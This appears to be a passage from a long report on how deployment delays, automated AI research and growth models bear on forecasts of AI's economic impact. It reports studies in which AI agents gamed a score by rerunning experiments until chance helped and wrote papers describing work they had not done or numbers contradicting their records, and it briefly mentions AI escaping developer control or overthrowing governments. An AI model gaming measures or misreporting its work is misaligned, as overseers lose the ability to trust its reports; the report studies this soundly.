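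### How delays change the curve

If AI becomes capable of the work in four sectors in the same year, and each sector takes eight years to adopt it, all four will change together eight years later. The delay gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't make the change less abrupt.

Unequal delays spread out the effects of a new capability. With delays of 1, 3, 8 and 15 years, the effects span 14 years even though the capability arrived everywhere at once. The last column of the table shows what happens if better AI arrives in year four and halves the remaining wait.

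| Sector | Delay at first | Year of change if delays stay fixed | Year of change if remaining delays halve in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 years | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 years | 8 | 6 |
| D | 15 years | 15 | 9.5 |
| Time from first change to last | | 14 years | 8.5 years |

Delays can make a gradual advance look sudden. Davidson expects weaker AI to face longer delays than stronger AI. If AI became capable in four sectors in years 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the delays were 13, 9, 5 and 1 years, all four sectors would change in year 13.

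The delays in these cases vary widely. Digital was using XCON nine months after McDermott's demonstration, while Waymo's public service came 25 years after Navlab 5 crossed the country. For most of those 25 years the cars could not yet do the job, so most of that gap was not an adoption delay. Epic's sepsis model gives a cleaner measure of adoption delay, since many hospitals were still using the first version three years after the better one came out.

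General-purpose AI should shorten some of these delays, but it would do less to shorten those caused by rules such as Germany's mammography guideline, at least until trials persuaded the people who write the rules to change them. Davidson expects such delays to make AI's effects arrive more slowly than its abilities, except that AI far beyond human ability might remove the delays itself.

### AI companies as their own customers

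The strongest argument against generalizing from these cases is that AI research can avoid most of the obstacles in them. A laboratory that wants its own model to write training code needs no outside customer, licence or insurer. Most mistakes waste computing time but injure nobody. XCON is the closest older parallel, because Digital used it on its own orders and could correct errors before they reached a customer.

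AI companies' own use of AI has grown very quickly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that, among the tenth of its researchers who use internal coding agents most, use rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider slower scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure is about half that threshold, if leading a task amounts to automating it.

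Heavy use does not prove that research is going faster, as METR's early study of programmers showed. METR has now looked for an effect on the models themselves. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

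The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on much of it. Still, a doubling is plausible. If Claude had automated 26 percent of research tasks, Davidson's formula would give a speed-up of between 1.35 and 2.5 times.

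### Better software on the same chips

AI could also improve quickly without any more chips. If AI systems could do all the research needed to improve AI software, they would find more efficient algorithms. The same chips could then run more or better AI researchers, which would find further improvements. People call the extreme version of this loop a *software-only singularity*.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before, which is less time if r is above 1 and more if r is below 1.

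Davidson estimates r at about 1.25, using historical data that include a "shaky" estimate of research spending. At that value, each doubling would take 13 percent less time than the last. Davidson also expects the first doubling after AI can do every cognitive task to take a month or less. If it took one month, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) would take about six months. If r were 0.8, they would take about two years. The data cannot clearly distinguish these values, and r may change as the easier discoveries run out.

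The loop also needs computation for experiments. If researchers spend 40 percent of a project waiting for training runs, even instant thinking would make the project only 2.5 times as fast, just as reading scans faster saves little time for a radiologist who spends most of the day on other work. More efficient software eases this limit by reducing the computation some experiments need. But researchers may need to test an idea on a very large model before they know whether it works, and a large training run can take months. Davidson recognises these limits and still expects AI to go from matching people at every cognitive task to far surpassing them in less than a year.

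Choosing which experiments to run matters more when computation is scarce. A researcher with good judgement may learn more from ten experiments than one with poor judgement learns from a thousand. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can direct research, not just carry it out.

### Can AI run a research project?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

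The agents did all the engineering without human help, but failed mainly in their research judgement. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

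This is a small test. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some experts thought tighter controls on the agent would have prevented some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a repost of a *Nature* report. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. A more serious limitation is that stronger models have come out since, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November.

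Agents also fail at tasks with a numerical score, so open-endedness does not explain every failure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, using 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. After adjusting for training time, the best agent achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. Two newer models that seemed to remember the paper also failed to match it, which suggests that agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

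The agents' reports were misleading too. When they could not make progress, they reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found a similar problem when nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open scientific questions. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the questions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. A laboratory that has to check every result benefits much less from producing results quickly, as software companies found with code review.

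AI may be able to do some of that checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Such agents would help a laboratory whose researchers have more ideas than they can test.

Mathematics shows how much AI can achieve when a result is easy to verify. Patel notes that in 2024 AI could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition. In 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered $1 million each. It did this without showing much ability to pose important new questions. Patel argues that AI companies need such questions less than mathematicians do, because the companies mainly want training methods that work.

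### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known scenario of a fast takeoff depends on automated AI research. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

They have since revised their forecasts in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is a system that an AI company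 would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

Part of that change came from faster progress on METR's tasks. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. That model's 80 percent horizon was about an hour. Judging how much ability a job requires from one strong performance is risky, as McDermott found after he judged XCON to be half finished.

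The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. They calculate that AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have, which puts it five months ahead of the original scenario.

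Musk's self-driving forecasts mostly slipped later, while these forecasts have changed with the evidence, which is a good reason to take them more seriously. But the November revision relies heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4 percent. A result this surprising should cast some doubt on the measurement as well as the old forecast. If the true acceleration were 1.4 times and AI caused 80 percent of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3 times.

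### Three positions in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of that transformation. Even if AI discovers drugs faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to run them. They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

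The German mammography guideline, the hospitals that kept Epic's old model and the small rise in software releases fit this position well. Baxter and the early self-driving cars fit less well, because they mainly lacked ability. Chat assistants also fit less well, because they spread without organisations having to change first. The Remote Labor Index fits poorly with the idea of a growing chasm, because AI has improved quickly on it even though people have to judge the results.

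Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI research has many measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and that progress on them produces more general ability.

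This view can easily account for Baxter and the early cars. Legal obstacles do not refute it either, because Patel's dates are for when AI will have an ability, not when people will use it. Epic's first sepsis model is harder to account for, because its good score did not mean it could warn doctors in time. Cindy Wu similarly objected that much AI research consists of turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot game. Patel replied that general improvements show up on many different measures, which makes gaming harder. The Epoch test is more direct evidence against the shortest dates, because the agents had a clear measure, failed to improve it much and tried to game it.

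Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, for which Erdil thinks the evidence is still too weak.

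Nearly all the case histories are consistent with Erdil's estimates, because 2040 leaves time for both long delays and missing abilities. That also means the cases provide little specific support for those estimates. Mathematics fits them least well, since AI advanced there much faster than forecasters expected. Anyone who expects AI research to improve more slowly has to explain why it differs from mathematics. The best explanation is probably that AI research requires large experiments, whereas a proof can be checked without months of training.

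### Risks that do not wait for wide use

Widespread job losses would require many employers to adopt AI, so the obstacles in the case histories would slow those losses. But an AI system that escaped its developer's control could do serious harm from inside one company. Davidson thinks AI could become capable of killing everyone before it adds $10 trillion a year to the economy, because deployment delays hold back the economic effect more than the danger.

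Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make automated researchers reliably follow human intentions. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. This is one expert's judgement, and informed people disagree widely. Erdil, for example, gives much lower odds.

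The evidence about the models that companies had in the summer is firmer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Low reliability also does less to prevent deliberate misuse than to keep a bad product off the market. A taxi company cannot operate a car that fails on most trips, but a criminal can use an AI system that succeeds in only one of 100 attempted break-ins, as long as the failed attempts take few resources and nobody traces them.

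## What do the cases imply for forecasts of economic growth?

A technology raises economic growth only if many people can rely on it for years, so obstacles to deployment should limit growth more than they limit the misuse of AI. Forecasters disagree enormously about how much. Some expect AI to add about a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year, while others think the world economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year. For comparison, MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts average growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, at about 3 percent a year since 1947.

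### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. The paper relies on Hulten's theorem: when some tasks become cheaper, productivity across the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of all costs times the average saving on them. If packaging makes up 5 percent of an economy's costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 1 percent.

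For AI, Acemoglu multiplies three numbers. About 20 percent of US work, measured by wages, consists of tasks that AI could affect. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23 percent of that work within ten years, which is the share Svanberg and colleagues found for visual tasks. AI would then cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent. This last figure comes from experiments with writing and customer support, in which AI saved an average of 27 percent of labour costs, and from labour's share of total costs, which is a little over half. The result is

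0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Total factor productivity, the output from each combined unit of labour and capital, would therefore be about 0.66 percent higher after ten years. GDP would rise by more, between 1.1 and 1.6 percent according to MIT, because firms invest more when they become more productive.

The table shows how the answer changes with larger inputs. Only the first row is Acemoglu's.

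| Work AI could affect | Share of it worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 28.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 28.8% | 11.5% |

Even the last row adds only about 1.1 percentage points a year, which would be a large change for a rich country but far below 30 percent.

The case histories are most useful for judging the share of tasks worth automating. The 23 percent estimate is probably too low for today's general-purpose AI, because it is based on the assumption that each task needs a separate system. But rules such as Germany's mammography guideline can keep people doing a task after it has become cheap to automate.

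The estimated cost saving could be too high, since experiments usually measure one task and firms sell finished products. When programmers produced more code, for example, software releases increased by much less. But the experiments used early language models, and newer ones may save more on each task.

Acemoglu's calculation covers only existing tasks that AI makes cheaper. It leaves out new kinds of work, and Acemoglu told MIT that nobody yet knows what those will be. It also leaves out faster research, which could raise productivity far more. If faster research added half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, productivity would be about 5 percent higher after ten years, nearly eight times the gain Acemoglu calculated. But ten years is a short time for discoveries to reach the market, especially if they need clinical trials or new factories.

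### How electricity changed factories

Small early gains can be a poor guide to later ones. In 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electricity had also taken decades to transform American factories. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

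A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that many owners at first added electric motors to this equipment. In *group drive*, each motor turned a section of shaft that powered several machines, so the factory kept much of its old layout.

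*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could occupy a lighter, single-story building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. These improvements were worth more than the energy savings, but most of them required a new or rebuilt factory.

Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but in the 1920s it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14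 major industry groups.

David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Ford's methods of mass production were also spreading. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of electricity, because cheap electricity made some of the changes easier.

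The surge was much smaller outside manufacturing. Over the decade, productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole. A technology can therefore transform one large sector without making the whole economy grow nearly as fast.

*Powering Up Productivity* challenges the idea that the gains came slowly. It uses industry and county data from 1890 to 1940 to compare places near early hydroelectric plants with places further away. Labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and firms soon invested more and reorganised their work. Both accounts could be partly right, since each factory might benefit quickly while national productivity rises slowly until most factories have cheap power. But if firms reorganised soon after they got electricity, slow reorganisation explains less of the national delay than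 David thought.

People may also have expected too much of computers. Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* compares their contribution to US growth with that of steam in Britain and electricity in the United States. Computers already contributed a relatively large amount before 1995, and Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

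*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a related measurement problem. A firm that adopts a new technology often has to make *complementary investments* in training, data and new ways of working. National statistics count the hours employees spend on these investments but mostly do not count the results as output, so measured productivity falls. It rises again when the investments start to increase measured output, so a graph of it looks like a J.

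Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to reorganising its records, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls 10 percent, even if the new records are worth as much as the ten missing units. The next year the ten return to production and, with better records, the 100 employees make 105 units. Measured productivity rises almost 17 percent, although the firm is only 5 percent more productive than it was at the start.

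Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the measured level of US productivity in 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher if it had counted hidden investments in computers and software. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody observes these investments directly, and the researchers had to infer their value partly from share prices.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data to look for a J-curve among American manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and older firms lost the most. Early adopters later grew faster. The estimated loss was just over 1 percentage point in a simple comparison but about 60 points after a correction for which firms chose to adopt AI, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The data end in 2021, before chat assistants, which need much less preparation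 than AI for a production line.

A fall in productivity is not evidence that a rise will follow, because a useful investment and a bad purchase can both begin with a fall. Only a later gain distinguishes them. Rapid-Line's early trouble with its Baxter robots looked like the start of a J-curve, but the company later sold them.

### Are adoption delays getting shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including steamships, electricity and the internet. Across nearly two centuries of data, countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delays shortened throughout the period, so the trend began long before computers.

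Chat assistants fit this trend well, because they gained more than a billion users within about four years. Driverless taxis fit it badly. They did not open to the public until 34 years after Carnegie Mellon's first self-driving van, mostly because the cars were not ready. The average of 45 years is therefore a poor forecast for any particular kind of AI.

Growth depends on both how soon a country adopts a technology and how much the country then uses it, and first use is a poor guide to how extensive that use becomes. In later research, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling behind in how intensively they used them.

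### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30 percent in world output in a single year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that ordinary economies are limited because they can add machines quickly but not workers. If AI could do people's jobs, a country could also build AI workers, use their output to pay for more, and repeat the process.

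By one estimate, an AI worker might cost about $15,000 in computing equipment and electricity, based on 2023 prices and a rough figure for how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, a country that invested 20 percent of its income could reach explosive growth without inventing anything new. But if the figure for the brain were ten times higher, explosive growth would look unlikely at 2023 prices. AI workers could also do research, so doubling their number might more than double output.

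This argument is about AI that can replace people across the economy. Any tasks that people still have to do would be weak links, as in software development. Economists call the resulting limit on growth a *Baumol effect*. Let f be the share of tasks that people still do, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low when one task cannot make up for another. If the automated tasks become almost free and everyone moves to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of

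(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for software. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.5 in their main example, based on studies of how easily machines replace workers. The table applies both values and spreads the gain over 10 or 40 years.

| Tasks people still do | Elasticity | Total rise in output | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 times | 10% | 2% |
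| 50% | 0.5 | 4 times | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 22 times | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 times | 58% | 12% |

Obstacles to deployment can raise f, as when a law or an insurer keeps tasks with people, or spread the gain over more years, as when hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI. Explosive growth appears in this table only when people keep a tenth of the tasks and the transition takes ten years. Growth of 8 or 12 percent a year over a 40-year transition would not be explosive, but it would still be far outside the experience of any rich country.

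The same formula shows why slow growth today is weak evidence against fast growth later. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by only 23 percent. Going from 80 to 90 percent automation quadruples output, because the workers it frees can move to the few remaining tasks that limit output. If each of these steps took five years, growth would be about 4 percent a year during the first and 32 percent during the second.

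Erdil and Besiroglu judge regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have an enormous incentive to allow such a valuable technology. They note that Britain banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated both bans. That history is good evidence that a country struggles to keep a technology from others, but weaker evidence about domestic rules on who may do a job, because those rules are easier to enforce and many people who do the job support them.

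They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and they concede that long delays are possible.

### What *GATE* leaves out

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), calculates how much a society would invest in AI if it wanted to maximise the value of its consumption over time. In the model, more investment buys more computation, which automates more tasks and raises output, and some of that output pays for further investment.

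With its standard settings, the model produces growth above 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, and 23 percent growth in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, although Potlogea helped develop the model. They then assumed that workers could never move to a different task, that investors were unsure how far automation could go, and that AI companies captured only part of the benefit of their research. With these assumptions, the model still produced growth of 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

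These results come from a model with few of the obstacles in the case histories. *GATE* charges firms more for equipment when they expand their stock of it quickly. A firm that adds an amount I to equipment worth K pays I + aI²/(2K), where a sets how fast the extra cost rises. With a equal to 2, a firm that expands its stock by 10 percent pays 10 percent more than the normal price for the new equipment, and a firm that expands by 50 percent pays 50 percent more. But the model includes no cost for redesigning a workplace or persuading a regulator.

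| | *GATE* | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment costs | Expanding equipment or computing quickly costs extra | Investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly |
| Regulation | No rules reserve jobs for people | Rules may delay growth but are unlikely to prevent it |
| Bottleneck tasks | They slow growth until AI can do everything | They could prevent explosive growth if people kept about a quarter of tasks and other work could not easily make up for them |

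Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* adds that the model lets software replace people in every task, when in practice many tasks would also need robots. Given the cases of Baxter and Optimus's hands, this is a large omission. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in fields other than AI, which makes its growth forecasts too low.

The model departs most clearly from reality on investment. Its standard settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho do not know the main reason for this gap, but think the world may be investing too little. Slow deployment is another plausible reason, because at a 10 percent discount rate, income that arrives 15 years late is worth less than a quarter as much today.

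### Karpathy and Patel on growth

In their 2025 interview, Karpathy told Patel that he had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in the GDP statistics and could not find them. Each spread so gradually that growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. He expects the same of AI, which he regards as a continuation of computing. He thinks it will do some things and fail at others, and that people will put it to use gradually.

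Patel replied that AI able to do whole jobs would be different because it would itself be labour. He argued that billions of AI workers, like skilled immigrants, could find their own place in the economy, start companies and invent products. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades, and to the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2 to 2 percent a year. Karpathy objected that this assumed a "discrete jump" for which he could find no precedent, and he doubted the statistics from before the Industrial Revolution.

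The electrification of factories is a problem for Karpathy's argument. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose more than fivefold in the 1920s, so a new technology can be visible in a sector's statistics even if its effect is smoothed out across the economy. His own guess that 10 to 20 percent of the economy is work that someone could do from home also points to faster growth than he suggests. If AI did all of that work at almost no cost within ten years, annual growth would be 1 to 2 percentage points higher, by the simple calculation that Acemoglu uses. Growth would stay near 2 percent only if AI took much longer to do this or if other sources of growth weakened.

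Patel's examples have a different weakness. Hong Kong and Shenzhen were catching up, so they could adopt machines and methods that richer places had already developed. An economy full of AI workers would soon have no richer economy to copy. Like Shenzhen, it would also need buildings, power and equipment for its new workers.

The case histories show how much work people had to do to make systems useful. Waymo's staff map every new city, and hospitals had to adjust Epic's sepsis model to their own patients. The cases cannot refute Patel's claim about AI that does whole jobs, because they involve narrower systems. But an AI that integrated itself would have to do the integration work as well as the job, and today's agents can do only part of this work.

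Suppose licensing laws and similar rules reserved 20 percent of all tasks for people. With an elasticity of 0.25, output could still grow to almost nine times its old level before those tasks stopped further growth. Legal limits in some professions could therefore coexist with a long period of fast growth elsewhere, provided that AI can do the other 80 percent of tasks.

Patel also speculated that pay might rise for people who do the last tasks AI cannot do, then fall suddenly when AI learns them. He wondered whether this was happening to radiologists. Karpathy doubted it, and AI still does too little of radiologists' work for their pay to be a good test.

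### What the figures can show so far

AI's effect on growth is easiest to see in investment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in June 2026 that the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it. General Motors' robots also raised measured investment in the 1980s. Much of the equipment in data centres is imported, and imports do not count towards US GDP, so the effect on growth is smaller than the spending suggests.

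Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration is, because customers have decided to pay. Patel observed in 2025 that, apart from ordinary chat subscriptions, AI companies' revenue came overwhelmingly from coding. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while most occupations change little.

Gains in coding alone could make Acemoglu's estimate look low. Suppose software developers earn 3 percent of US wages and AI lets them produce 30 percent more releases for the same cost. The 30 percent is one of the reported figures, and it would cut the cost of each release by 23 percent. Since labour is a little over half of all costs, this would raise productivity by about 0.03 × 0.23 × 0.535, or 0.37 percent, more than half of what Acemoglu expects from all occupations in ten years. The calculation assumes the extra releases are as valuable as the old ones, which is doubtful because app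 use did not rise.

Economists cannot yet settle the argument with national productivity figures. US output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent in both 2024 and 2025, close to its long-run average of 2 percent, and the measured figure may be too low because it leaves out some of firms' investment in AI. Productivity growth also varies a lot from year to year. If it typically varies by 1.5 percentage points, economists would need about (2 × 1.5/1)² = 9 years of data to be reasonably sure of a 1-point rise. The gain Acemoglu predicts, less than 0.07 points a year, would take about 2,000 years to detect, but a 10-point rise would be clear in the first year.
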